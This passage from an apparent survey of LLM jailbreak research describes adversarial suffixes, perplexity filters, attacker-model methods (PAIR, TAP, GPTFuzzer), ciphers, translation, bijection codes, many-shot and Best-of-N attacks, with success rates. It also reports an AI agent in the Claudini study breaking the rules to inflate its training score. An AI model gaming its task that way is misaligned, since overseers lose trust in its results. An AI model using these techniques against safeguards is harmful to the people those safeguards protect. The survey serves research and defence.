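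Meade and colleagues tested transfer more systematically, on 13 open models. They subtracted the harmful answers each model gave without a suffix, and identified harmful answers with a model trained for that purpose, whereas Zou and colleagues had checked for refusal phrases. Using the same source models as Zou and colleagues, they found no average increase in harmful answers on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had gone through preference training. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat, in either direction. On commercial models, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

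Meade, Patel and Reddy use "universal" in their title to mean working across different models, which this report calls transfer, and their results show suffixes working on many new requests to the same model. The title of their later journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), omits the phrase "not universal". They argue that a few successful transfers had led people to expect suffixes to work on almost any model, but they do not accuse Zou and colleagues of reporting false numbers.

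Newer results fit that objection. Xu and colleagues optimised a suffix on Vicuna-7B that had an attack success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, 6% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% on Gemini 2 Flash. These figures may overstate the method's success, because the test included the 25 requests used in the search. Plain GCG scored 30%, 0%, 4% and 0% on the same models, respectively.

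Xiao and colleagues, however, found that suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat transferred well to a later Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Plain GCG succeeded on 44.8% of requests and their improved version on 56.7%. On Gemma-7B, another Google model, the rates were 5.8% and 7.2%. The two studies used different source models, requests and judges, and neither study subtracted the requests that a target would have answered anyway. Any of these factors could explain much of the gap between 0% and 44.8% for plain GCG on two small Gemini models.

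### Filters that look for gibberish

A service can also block suffixes without retraining its model, because most GCG suffixes look nothing like ordinary writing. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of *n* tokens, its logarithm is

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a set threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let every plain AdvBench request through, then tested the filter against GCG suffixes on five open models. It caught every suffix on four of the models and missed 1% on the fifth. A second version, which checks the text ten tokens at a time, missed none.

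GCG has trouble avoiding the filter even when the attacker knows about it. Jain and colleagues added perplexity to the loss so the search would prefer more natural text. By the time the suffixes were natural enough for 20% to pass the stricter filter, they worked barely better than no attack. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten helped somewhat, and 32% then passed. Attackers in computer vision usually meet two such goals at once without much difficulty, but a search over text has far fewer small adjustments to choose from.

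This weakens the claim that GCG is adaptable. A developer who trains a model to resist one suffix can expect the attacker to find another, but a perplexity filter catches the new suffix for the same reason it caught the old one.

However, the stricter filter also blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions, which may contain code, lists or odd phrasing. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the filter would block nearly 900 harmless prompts for each attack it caught. Jain and colleagues call this rate untenable for a filter that simply rejects prompts and suggest passing suspicious ones to further checks.

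Other researchers have tried to make the search produce readable text. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) still describes GCG suffixes as easy for perplexity filters to flag, and uses a different kind of text generator to write fluent prompts instead. It also notes that AutoDAN, an earlier method that uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable jailbreaks, can change the user's request when it rewrites a prompt, so that the model answers a different question.

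### Faster searches, and searches that AI agents design

Much of the later work tries to get better results from the same amount of computation. Xu and colleagues noticed that a model may produce the agreeable opening and then refuse anyway, or give a harmless answer that only looks like compliance. TAO-Attack therefore penalises refusals that follow the opening and, once those stop, penalises the harmless answers too. GCG may also rank a token swap highly because it would change the input a lot, even if the change is not quite in the right direction, so TAO-Attack checks the direction first.

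Given the same starting suffix, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat in an average of 305 steps, while I-GCG, an earlier improvement on GCG, succeeded on 68% in an average of 604 steps. At 256 trials per step, TAO-Attack needed about 78,000 evaluations, less than a third of the usual figure for GCG. Xu and colleagues had human annotators confirm the successes, so a lenient automatic judge is unlikely to explain the result. When both methods started from a suffix that already worked on an easy request, they reached 100% on three open models, but finding that first suffix took another 1,000 steps.

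GCG refines one suffix for the whole search, and may use most of its steps improving a poor one. Xiao and colleagues' program, BOSS, divides the same 500 steps among several suffixes. It runs ten searches of 30 steps each, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each. It also gives extra weight to the requests on which a suffix does worst, because with a plain average the search keeps working on easy requests after the suffix already succeeds on them. The average success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

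Another approach avoids starting a new search each time. AmpleGCG, from 2024, is a model trained on successful GCG suffixes that can quickly generate hundreds of new ones. *SALSA* (November 2026) also draws suffixes from a learned distribution. These faster methods may succeed less often. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, AmpleGCG succeeded on 28% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 54% for GCG.

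*Claudini* hands the design of the search to AI agents. The researchers gave an agent 33 existing methods, their scores and a fixed amount of computing, and told it to write a better algorithm, test it and repeat. Most of the runs used Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment the agent developed algorithms by trying to make three small open models output random tokens. The researchers then tried the best algorithm on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). The algorithm succeeded in every case, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The goal was only to make the model output one harmless word, so this was not a jailbreak, but it shows that the algorithm works on a defended model that wasn't used to develop it.

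The agents also worked directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safeguard classifier from OpenAI. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the best new algorithm got past it 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one. Each attack could use up to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, which would take about 50 minutes on a processor performing 10<sup>14</sup> a second.

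These experiments come closer to a real test of adaptability than AutoBreach's definition does, because they set a budget and leave most of the work to a program. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Most of their improvements combined or tuned existing methods, and an agent that started with only GCG did far worse, even with internet access. Agents also cheated. Late in one run, Claude began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points, which improved its training score but not its results on new targets. The researchers allowed humans to intervene when this happened.

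GCG remains a standard way to test open models. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) ran it for only 150 steps per request, or 76,800 evaluations at the usual setting. It succeeded on 44% to 54% of requests to a model built on Llama-2-7B and 28% of requests to one built on the newer Llama-3-8B. Newer training may have made the search harder, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

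### What open models cannot tell us about closed ones

An attacker who has a model's weights has little need for a jailbreak because, as Jain and colleagues point out, they could retrain the model until it stops refusing. For misuse, a suffix that works on an open model therefore matters mainly if it also works on a closed one, and the evidence is weakest on that point.

When a suffix fails on a closed model, outsiders cannot tell why. The 2.1% success rate on Claude 2 might reflect better safety training, a hidden filter or a lack of resemblance to Vicuna. Meade and colleagues largely left commercial models out of their analysis because these models' filters and system prompts are unknown, and companies may have patched them against known suffixes without telling anyone.

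Failure to transfer is also weak evidence that a model is safe. In Meade and colleagues' tests, suffixes from other models did not help jailbreak Llama-2-7B-Chat, yet TAO-Attack jailbroke it on every request by searching on the model directly. A closed model that resists transferred suffixes might be just as vulnerable to someone who obtained its weights.

Results on open models can also make the danger look greater than it is. Most of these experiments used models with two to nine billion weights, many of them released in 2023 or 2024. The experiments usually did not include the classifiers and account monitoring that protect commercial services.

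Developers do not face the same uncertainty, because they have their own models' weights and can run the search before release. *Claudini* argues that attacks designed by AI agents should be the minimum test for any new defence, since a defence that fails against them can hardly be called robust.

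## Experiments through the chat interface: role-play and attacker models

An attacker with only black-box access can still look for a readable prompt that makes answering seem appropriate. People wrote the early prompts by hand. Since 2023, researchers have used attacker models to do much of the writing, usually with tens of queries per request. But most of these methods start a new search for every request.

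### Handwritten scenarios

In the simplest scenario, a persona, the attacker asks the model to play a character who ignores rules, then puts the request to that character. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, is a well-known example. Users share templates for these prompts on websites, with a gap where the attacker can insert any request. Chao and colleagues tried ten of the most popular templates on 100 requests. The average template succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna-13B, 20% to GPT-3.5, 17% to Gemini Pro, 3% to GPT-4, and 0% to Llama-2 and two Claude models.

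The best templates do much better than the average one. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried 77 handwritten templates on 100 questions in *GPTFUZZER*. The best one worked for 99% of the questions on an earlier version of GPT-3.5, but only 20% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A handwritten template can therefore be universal in the ordinary sense, at least on a weakly defended model. Its weakness is that many people use the same text. Chao and colleagues point out that a filter could recognise the distinctive wording. Yu and colleagues show a template that stopped working after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and worked again once they added new text at the beginning.

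Other scenarios suit only one request. Suppose again that a model refuses to give soup recipes. A story in which a grandmother teaches a child to make leek soup gives the model a reason to describe each step. But an attacker who wants a spreadsheet that scales soup recipes for a canteen needs another pretext. Yu and colleagues left such templates out of their collection because someone would have to edit them for each question.

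Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DeepInception*, tried to write a story template that would fit any request. Their prompt asks the model to invent a scene with several characters, each of whom invents another scene, through several layers. In each layer the characters discuss the request, and the model summarises what they said. The attacker fills in the request, the type of scene and the numbers of characters and layers. On Llama-2, combining varied scenes with nested layers produced more harmful answers than either did alone. Adding layers helped up to a point, but with too many the model sometimes forgot the request.

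Li and colleagues report a harmfulness percentage, which is different from a success rate. GPT-4 scores each answer, apparently from 1 to 5, so a complete refusal would still count as 20%. On requests from AdvBench, DeepInception scored 55.6% on GPT-3.5, 41.6% on GPT-4 and 46.4% on GPT-4o. On requests from Jailbench, it scored between 22.2% and 22.8% on the same three models, barely above the score for a refusal. Even within AdvBench, scores ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on the topic. These figures give little support to the *AutoBreach* paper's rating of the attack as universal.

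Scores on Jailbench recovered when Li and colleagues added a second language model that read the target's story and asked follow-up questions about it. Unlike a fixed story, this attacker model could adjust to each request. The scores rose to 69.9% on GPT-3.5, 42.0% on GPT-4 and 57.4% on GPT-4o.

### PAIR: propose, test, score and revise

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023 and updated in 2024, leaves the writing of each prompt to the attacker model. One conversation goes as follows:

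1. The attacker model reads instructions that name the harmful request and suggest a kind of persuasion. It then writes a prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the judge's score. It notes what to improve and writes another prompt.

For leek soup, the attacker model might first claim to be a chef, read the refusal, and try again as a historian of peasant cooking. PAIR runs 30 such conversations with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request.

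With the open model Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna-13B on 88% of 100 requests, Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-3.5 on 51% and GPT-4 on 48%. It did badly on the models with the heaviest safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests to Llama-2, 3% to Claude 1 and 0% to Claude 2. A successful search on Vicuna took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents.

Revising prompts contributed less to PAIR's success than the design might suggest. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, so much of PAIR's success came from trying many different openings. When Chao and colleagues stopped the attacker model from writing down what to improve, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. The unaltered method had a success rate of 88% in the main experiment, so the six-point drop may be little more than chance. Removing the handwritten examples from the attacker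 model's instructions had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 76%.

The query counts also understate how many queries a jailbreak takes, because Chao and colleagues average them over successful searches only. On GPT-4 the average was 23.7, but 52 of the 100 requests failed, and each failure would have used all 90 queries. If those are included, an attacker would send about 121 queries per jailbreak. The same calculation gives about 22 for Vicuna and over 2,200 for Llama-2.

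PAIR's prompts are much harder to catch with a perplexity filter than GCG's suffixes. On Vicuna, the filter lowered PAIR's success rate from 88% to 81% and GCG's from 56% to 3%. On GPT-3.5, however, it lowered PAIR's rate from 51% to 17%, so readable prompts do not always get past it.

### TAP: branching and pruning

A PAIR conversation follows a single line of attempts, even when it is making no progress. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which follows several lines at once. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt it is still working on. Before the target sees them, an evaluator model removes any that no longer match the original request. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. TAP runs for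 up to ten rounds.

In the soup example, a variation about cleaning a soup bowl would probably get an answer, but not a recipe. Deleting it early saves a query and stops the search from drifting towards questions the target readily answers.

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on 50 AdvBench requests, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. Unlike Chao and colleagues, they averaged the number of queries over all requests, including failed ones. PAIR apparently had a limit of 60 queries here, because that was its average on Llama-2, where every search failed.

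| Target (2023–2024) | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| PaLM-2 | 86% | 27.6 | 98% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
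| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

On GPT-4 Turbo, this works out at about 27 queries per jailbreak for TAP and 107 for PAIR. Without branching, TAP succeeded on 48% of requests to that model, despite using more queries than the full method. Without pruning off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72%, but its average rose to 55.4 queries per request. Branching therefore accounts for most of TAP's higher success rate, and pruning for most of its saving in queries.

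The finished prompts sometimes work on other models. Of 42 jailbreaks that TAP found on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 worked on GPT-4o, ten on PaLM-2, six on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama-2. Each prompt was still written for a single request.

Researchers continue to build on the design. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) uses TAP's search as the base for an attack that adopts several identities.

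### GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN: breeding new prompts from old ones

Yu and colleagues based GPTFuzzer on fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many altered inputs until one makes it crash. GPTFuzzer begins with the 77 handwritten templates. In each round it picks one and asks ChatGPT to write a new template in a similar style, combine the template with another, add text to it, shorten it or rephrase it. GPTFuzzer then inserts a harmful question into the new template, sends the result to the target model and keeps the template if the judge counts the answer as a jailbreak.

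The program also has to choose which template to alter next. One standard rule gives each template a score:

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the template's average reward so far, *n* is how often the program has picked it, *N* is the total number of rounds and *c* is a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. Yu and colleagues found that this rule could keep picking templates from one family, so they replaced it with a tree search that lowers the reward for long lines of descent.

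The hardest test used 46 questions on which all 77 templates had failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat, with up to 500 queries for each. Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama-2, even when they started from templates that had failed. Their templates also worked on models and questions not used in the search, succeeding 95% of the time on PaLM-2, 90% on Claude 2 and 61% on Bard, an earlier Google chatbot.

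The Claude 2 result is surprising, since PAIR scored 0% on that model and transferred GCG suffixes only 2.1%. But the requests were different, and Yu and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak even if it came with warnings, so the 90-point gap doesn't show how much better the method is. GPTFuzzer does have an advantage over PAIR and TAP because it produces templates that an attacker can reuse for other requests.

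Liu and colleagues introduced AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm, in 2023. It starts with a group of handwritten prompts, scores them, and produces the next group by mixing and altering the best. As in GCG, the scores come from the probability the target assigns to an agreeable opening, so AutoDAN can improve a prompt before any version has succeeded. Getting that probability requires white-box access. Li and colleagues tested AutoDAN on three open models and got harmfulness scores of 86.8% on Vicuna, 71.6% on Falcon and 23.2% on Llama-2. A score of 20% probably means a refusal, so AutoDAN failed almost completely on Llama-2.

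### Crescendo: one small step at a time

With PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer, the attacker tries to get the whole answer from a single message. Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024, spreads the request over a conversation. An attacker who wants the leek soup recipe might begin with the history of French farmhouse cooking, move on to the vegetables farmers grew, and later ask how a cook would have combined them. Each message counts as a query and asks for only slightly more than the last, and the target's earlier answers make the next step look natural.

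Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison of Crescendo with the other methods in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, where they gave each method the same number of queries. Crescendo did worse than PAIR and TAP overall, but better on the more robust targets. They attribute its original success to its attacker model, GPT-4, which was very capable at the time. If they are right, the quality of the attacker matters at least as much as escalating slowly.

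### What people still write by hand

Nobody has to write individual jailbreaks for these programs, but they all start from human work. PAIR's attacker model works from three handwritten sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The role-play version found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna, so success depended heavily on a strategy that a person had thought of. TAP needs instructions for the attacker and two more sets for the evaluator, one for scoring answers and one for spotting off-topic prompts. GPTFuzzer starts from templates that other people had already written and tested, and Yu and colleagues also labelled 7,700 answers by hand to train its judge.

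The starting prompts, or seeds, also affect the results. Hsu, Su and Chen (2025), in *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, ran AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and their own method, JUMP++, from three sets of seeds. All three methods tended to do best with the seeds that Hsu and colleagues had written for the experiment. A published success rate for one of these programs therefore depends partly on how well its seeds were written.

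A version of JUMP that started without handwritten prompts gives some idea of how much handwork helps. It used an open target's probabilities to search for a set of suffixes that would work on many requests. On unseen requests to Llama-2, at least one of up to ten attempts succeeded about 47% of the time. But the text was very unnatural, and making it more readable lowered the success rate by more than ten percentage points on both Llama models tested. Hsu and colleagues recovered much of the loss by starting from a handwritten template.

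Most of this work is done only once. After Chao and colleagues had written PAIR's instructions, anyone could run it on thousands of requests without writing more prompts. Inventing a story for each request takes much more manual effort, so the criticism about handwork applies much more strongly to DAN than to PAIR. But more work may be needed when a developer strengthens a model. Chao and colleagues say that targets such as Llama-2 and Claude may require more manual effort, including changes to PAIR's templates. PAIR is not fully adaptable if a person has to make those changes.

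PAIR has to run a new search for every request. At 121 queries per jailbreak, it would need about 1,200 queries to get ten answers from GPT-4, most of them failures that the service could log. A reusable template or suffix might get the same number of answers with ten queries.

### Stronger attackers and the capability gap

If the attacker model does most of the writing, a better model should write better jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues tested this with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, using PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and the persuasion-based PAP. Models with safety training often refuse to help with an attack, so the researchers first had to remove that training from their 22 attacker models, which took close to 1,500 harmful examples. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

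An attacker model's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Scores in social science subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuading a model draws on the same abilities as understanding people, though they acknowledge that the correlation does not prove this.

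Better targets were also harder to jailbreak, so Panfilov and colleagues modelled success as a function of the gap between the two. If *a* is the attacker's score on the test and *t* is the target's, both as fractions, the gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and their median curve predicts the attack success rate (ASR) from it:

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

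When attacker and target are equally capable, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on the test. Its predicted success rate against a target that scored 85% is 5%.

Panfilov and colleagues use the same curve to forecast how well people will do against future models, assuming that a human attacker would score 89.8%. By the formula, that person would succeed on 49% of requests to a target scoring 85%, but only 11% to one scoring 95%. The forecast applies the curve for the four automated methods to a human's test score. Real attackers reuse what they learn from one request on the next, while PAIR and TAP start again each time, a limitation that Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. People may therefore succeed more often than the curve predicts.

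The curve also fits some models badly. Four early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, probably because their particular safety training outweighed the gap in ability. Panfilov and colleagues excluded these models when they measured how well target ability predicts vulnerability. Developers can't rely on the gap staying favourable, because a deployed model stays the same while newer attackers improve.

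Changing the judge inside PAIR's loop made almost no difference to whether at least one of 25 attempts succeeded. A better judge only helped pick out the best prompt. An attacker who can check the answers afterwards therefore has little need for an expensive judge or carefully written scoring instructions, which reduces the handwork a little.

A smaller study also credits the attacker model, on weaker evidence. *AB jailbreaking* describes a method that combines an attacker model with a search for suffixes, and reports an average success rate of 93% on open models with about seven billion weights. The researchers attribute a 99% rate on one list of requests to using a larger attacker, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they used that attacker only on that list, so the requests may have been easier.

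### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, which lets them plan a conversation without showing the plan to the target. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models one set of instructions and a harmful goal, then let them talk to nine target models for ten turns each. The attackers used no tree of prompts or pool of templates, and no human helped them during the conversation.

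Three language models scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. DeepSeek-R1 got an answer with the top score from at least one target on 90% of the 70 requests. The figure was 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3 235B.

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% is even more generous, because it counts a request as a success if at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top score. Of the 70 requests, 68 met that standard, but with ten turns per pairing, each had 360 chances. The results for individual targets are more useful to a developer, and they vary widely. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of requests, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two requests out of 70.

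Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. When they sent the requests directly, even the most compliant target gave top-scoring answers to only about 4% of them. They also gave the same attack instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and tested it on a random selection of requests. Only four of the targets' 900 answers got the top score. They conclude that reasoning is essential to a high success rate. That may be true of their simple set-up, but PAIR and TAP had already succeeded with much weaker attackers that did not reason in this way. Reasoning seems to replace some of the external machinery that those methods use.

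Ability alone was not enough either. Qwen3 235B often told the target what it was planning, or forgot its role and started preventing the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes succeeded, recognised what it had obtained and withdrew on ethical grounds. Panfilov and colleagues would not have seen this kind of withdrawal, because they had trained the refusals out of their attackers.

Stronger attacker models weaken the criticism that jailbreaking depends too much on handwork, but less than the word "autonomous" implies. Hagendorff and colleagues pretested extensively to refine the attackers' instructions, which explained how to handle refusals and suggested ways to persuade the target. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The attackers' tactics, such as flattery and educational pretexts, came mostly from the instructions, and Hagendorff and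 colleagues saw little additional creativity. Still, the attackers used the same instructions for every request and target, so the human effort per jailbreak was small.

They also tried adding a fixed reminder to every message as a defence. It told the target to refuse if the conversation had asked for or escalated towards anything harmful. With the reminder in place, only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages got a top score. DeepSeek-R1 still had its original instructions, and the experiment did not test whether it could have got around the reminder without a person rewriting those instructions.

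## Experiments with fixed rewriting rules: ciphers, languages and codes

PAIR and TAP start a new search for every request, whereas an attacker can reuse a fixed rewriting rule. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse baking questions, and the rule is to write the question backwards. "How long do I bake scones" becomes "senocs ekab I od gnol woh". A few lines of code can apply the same rule to a thousand questions with very little computation.

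A rule may be easy to reuse, but it works only if the target model understands the backwards question, does not refuse it and writes an answer that makes sense.

### CipherChat

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested whether safety training in ordinary language also covers ciphers. Their method, CipherChat, encodes the request and sends it with a system prompt that explains the cipher and gives three encoded examples of harmful exchanges. A program then decodes the answer. They tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with 199 requests in each of 11 subject areas, in English and Chinese.

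These are their results for English requests about crime. An answer counts as sensible if it is natural and relevant, whether or not it is harmful. The Caesar cipher shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, and ASCII replaces each character with its computer code.

| Cipher (2023) | GPT-3.5 sensible | GPT-4 sensible | GPT-3.5 harmful | GPT-4 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
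| Caesar | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| ASCII | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |

GPT-3.5 was safe from the Caesar cipher only because it couldn't use the cipher. GPT-4 could, and it gave harmful answers to almost three-quarters of the requests. But a model that can read a cipher isn't always vulnerable to it. Claude 2 gave sensible answers to 96% of the ASCII requests, and none were harmful.

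The examples in the system prompt mattered as much as the cipher. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.3% to 2.0% with ASCII and from 73.4% to 25.6% with Caesar. Harmful examples in plain English, with no cipher, produced harmful answers to only 1.0% of requests, so the ASCII attack rarely worked without both the cipher and the harmful examples.

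In one CipherChat variant, GPT-4 was told that the conversation was in cipher, but everything was in plain English. It still gave harmful answers to 70.9% of requests, so CipherChat's success can't be entirely due to text that safety training failed to recognise.

### Who controls the system prompt

CipherChat puts its explanation and examples in the system prompt, which users of a public chat page can't change. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found attacks significantly harder without control of the system prompt.

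Yuan and colleagues' tests give some idea of how much the attack depends on those instructions. When they removed the part assigning GPT-4 the role of cipher expert but kept the examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 73.4% to 52.8% with Caesar and from 68.3% to 57.8% with ASCII, and rose slightly with Morse code. The rate for the variant without a real cipher fell from 70.9% to 1.0%, and for the most effective Chinese encoding from 46.2% to 2.5%.

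The English ciphers therefore depended much less on the role instruction than the other versions. But the experiment did not test a public chat page, where the attacker would also have to move the examples into an ordinary message. A model might treat the examples differently there.

### Translation into languages with little training data

A translation attack needs no special instructions, so it works equally well on a public page. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated all 520 AdvBench instructions into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent each translation to GPT-4, translated the answer back into English and had people judge it.

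GPT-4 complied with about 1% of requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Its compliance rate did not exceed 14% in any of the eight languages with more training data. An attacker who could try Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani on each request would have succeeded on 79%. The Zulu result is the better measure of a single rule, because the combined figure allows four attempts per request. Using Zulu alone, an attacker needed about two queries per jailbreak.

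Translation cost two cents per 1,000 characters, so translating a 2,000-character answer back into English cost four cents. However, about two-thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, and GPT-4 sometimes misread a request, for example by taking a computer "script" for a theatre script. Even successful answers tended to be less detailed than those from a popular role-play prompt.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested translated requests on seven newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and kept only the 47 requests that machine translation had handled best. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of single translated requests, with a high of 17.4% in isiZulu. In 2023, Deng and colleagues had recorded 83.49% for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5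 Turbo, using the larger collection from which the 47 requests came. The drop is large enough to take seriously, even though the models and requests differ.

Conversations over several messages still worked, but translation no longer helped. With machine-translated messages, the average success rate was 72.7% in English, 69.4% in Afrikaans, 62.3% in Kiswahili, 49.1% in isiZulu and 45.7% in isiXhosa.

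Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates mainly to poor translation, because success rose by about 12 percentage points in isiXhosa and isiZulu when native speakers took over. But success also rose by 15 points in English, where no translation was needed. The speakers could change their approach after reading each answer, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

### Bijection learning: a code taught in the prompt

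Ciphers and languages are limited in number, and the target model must already have learned them. Yuan and colleagues tried to get around this by inventing a cipher that paired letters at random, but it failed even with more than ten examples. They concluded that models could use a letter-by-letter cipher only if it had appeared in their pretraining data.

A year later, Huang and colleagues used bijection learning to teach newer models random codes. Each code is a bijection, a one-to-one pairing of letters with other letters, numbers or tokens, so the attacker can always decode the answer. The alphabet alone can be rearranged in 26! ways, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so a developer cannot block the codes one by one.

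Huang and colleagues compared bijection learning with 11 older published encodings, counting a request as jailbroken if any of the 11 worked. On HarmBench, the older encodings together succeeded on 20.9% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while bijection learning succeeded on 86.3% with 20 tries. On the 50-request version of AdvBench, bijection learning succeeded on 94% with only nine tries, while the older encodings failed on every request.

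The program can also make a code easier or harder by changing how many letters it replaces. Smaller models understood and refused requests written in an easy code, but wrote nonsense when the code was very hard. The attack worked best with codes of medium difficulty, where the model could still answer but refused less often.

Huang and colleagues suggest that translating takes up so much of the model's capacity that it becomes worse at recognising harmful requests. They support this by showing that models score lower on ordinary knowledge questions as the code gets harder. They contrast this explanation with Wei and colleagues' theory of mismatched generalisation, but the results fit both, because a harder code also looks less like anything in safety training.

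The code difficulty that works best varies between models, which makes published success rates hard to interpret. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reran bijection learning on three small open models, with 36 settings and 100 requests for each. Results depended heavily on the setting. Far more requests succeeded under at least one setting than under the single best one, so testing only one code can make a model look safer than it is.

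Using a second model to screen requests and answers did not help much either. Huang and colleagues used one copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to screen the requests and answers of another. The attack success rate fell by ten percentage points, and each request took three model calls instead of one.

### Many-shot prompting

Many-shot prompting also teaches the target through examples, but in plain language. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then adds the real request. The model tends to continue the pattern. For the baking model, the prompt could contain hundreds of questions about cakes and pastry, each with a helpful reply. Anil and colleagues described the attack in 2024, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) notes that it worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta.

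The attack gets stronger in a regular way as the number of examples *n* increases. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, then approximately

$$-\log p = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* and $\alpha$ are constants for a given model and task. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the left-hand side is 8 with 16 examples, which means a probability of 0.03%. With 64 examples the left-hand side halves to 4, and the probability rises to 1.8%. With 256 examples it is 2, and the probability is 13.5%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* confirmed this kind of relationship on Llama 3.1-8B.

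The same examples can come before any request, so the attack is as reusable as a cipher. It also counts as a single query, although the attacker has to send hundreds of example exchanges each time.

### Best-of-N: repetition without a rule to learn

In Best-of-N sampling, a program makes small random changes to a request, such as shuffling letters inside words, switching capitals and altering characters, and sends versions until one gets a harmful answer. The method needs no cipher or examples. The baking question might go out as "hOw lnog do I bAke scnoes".

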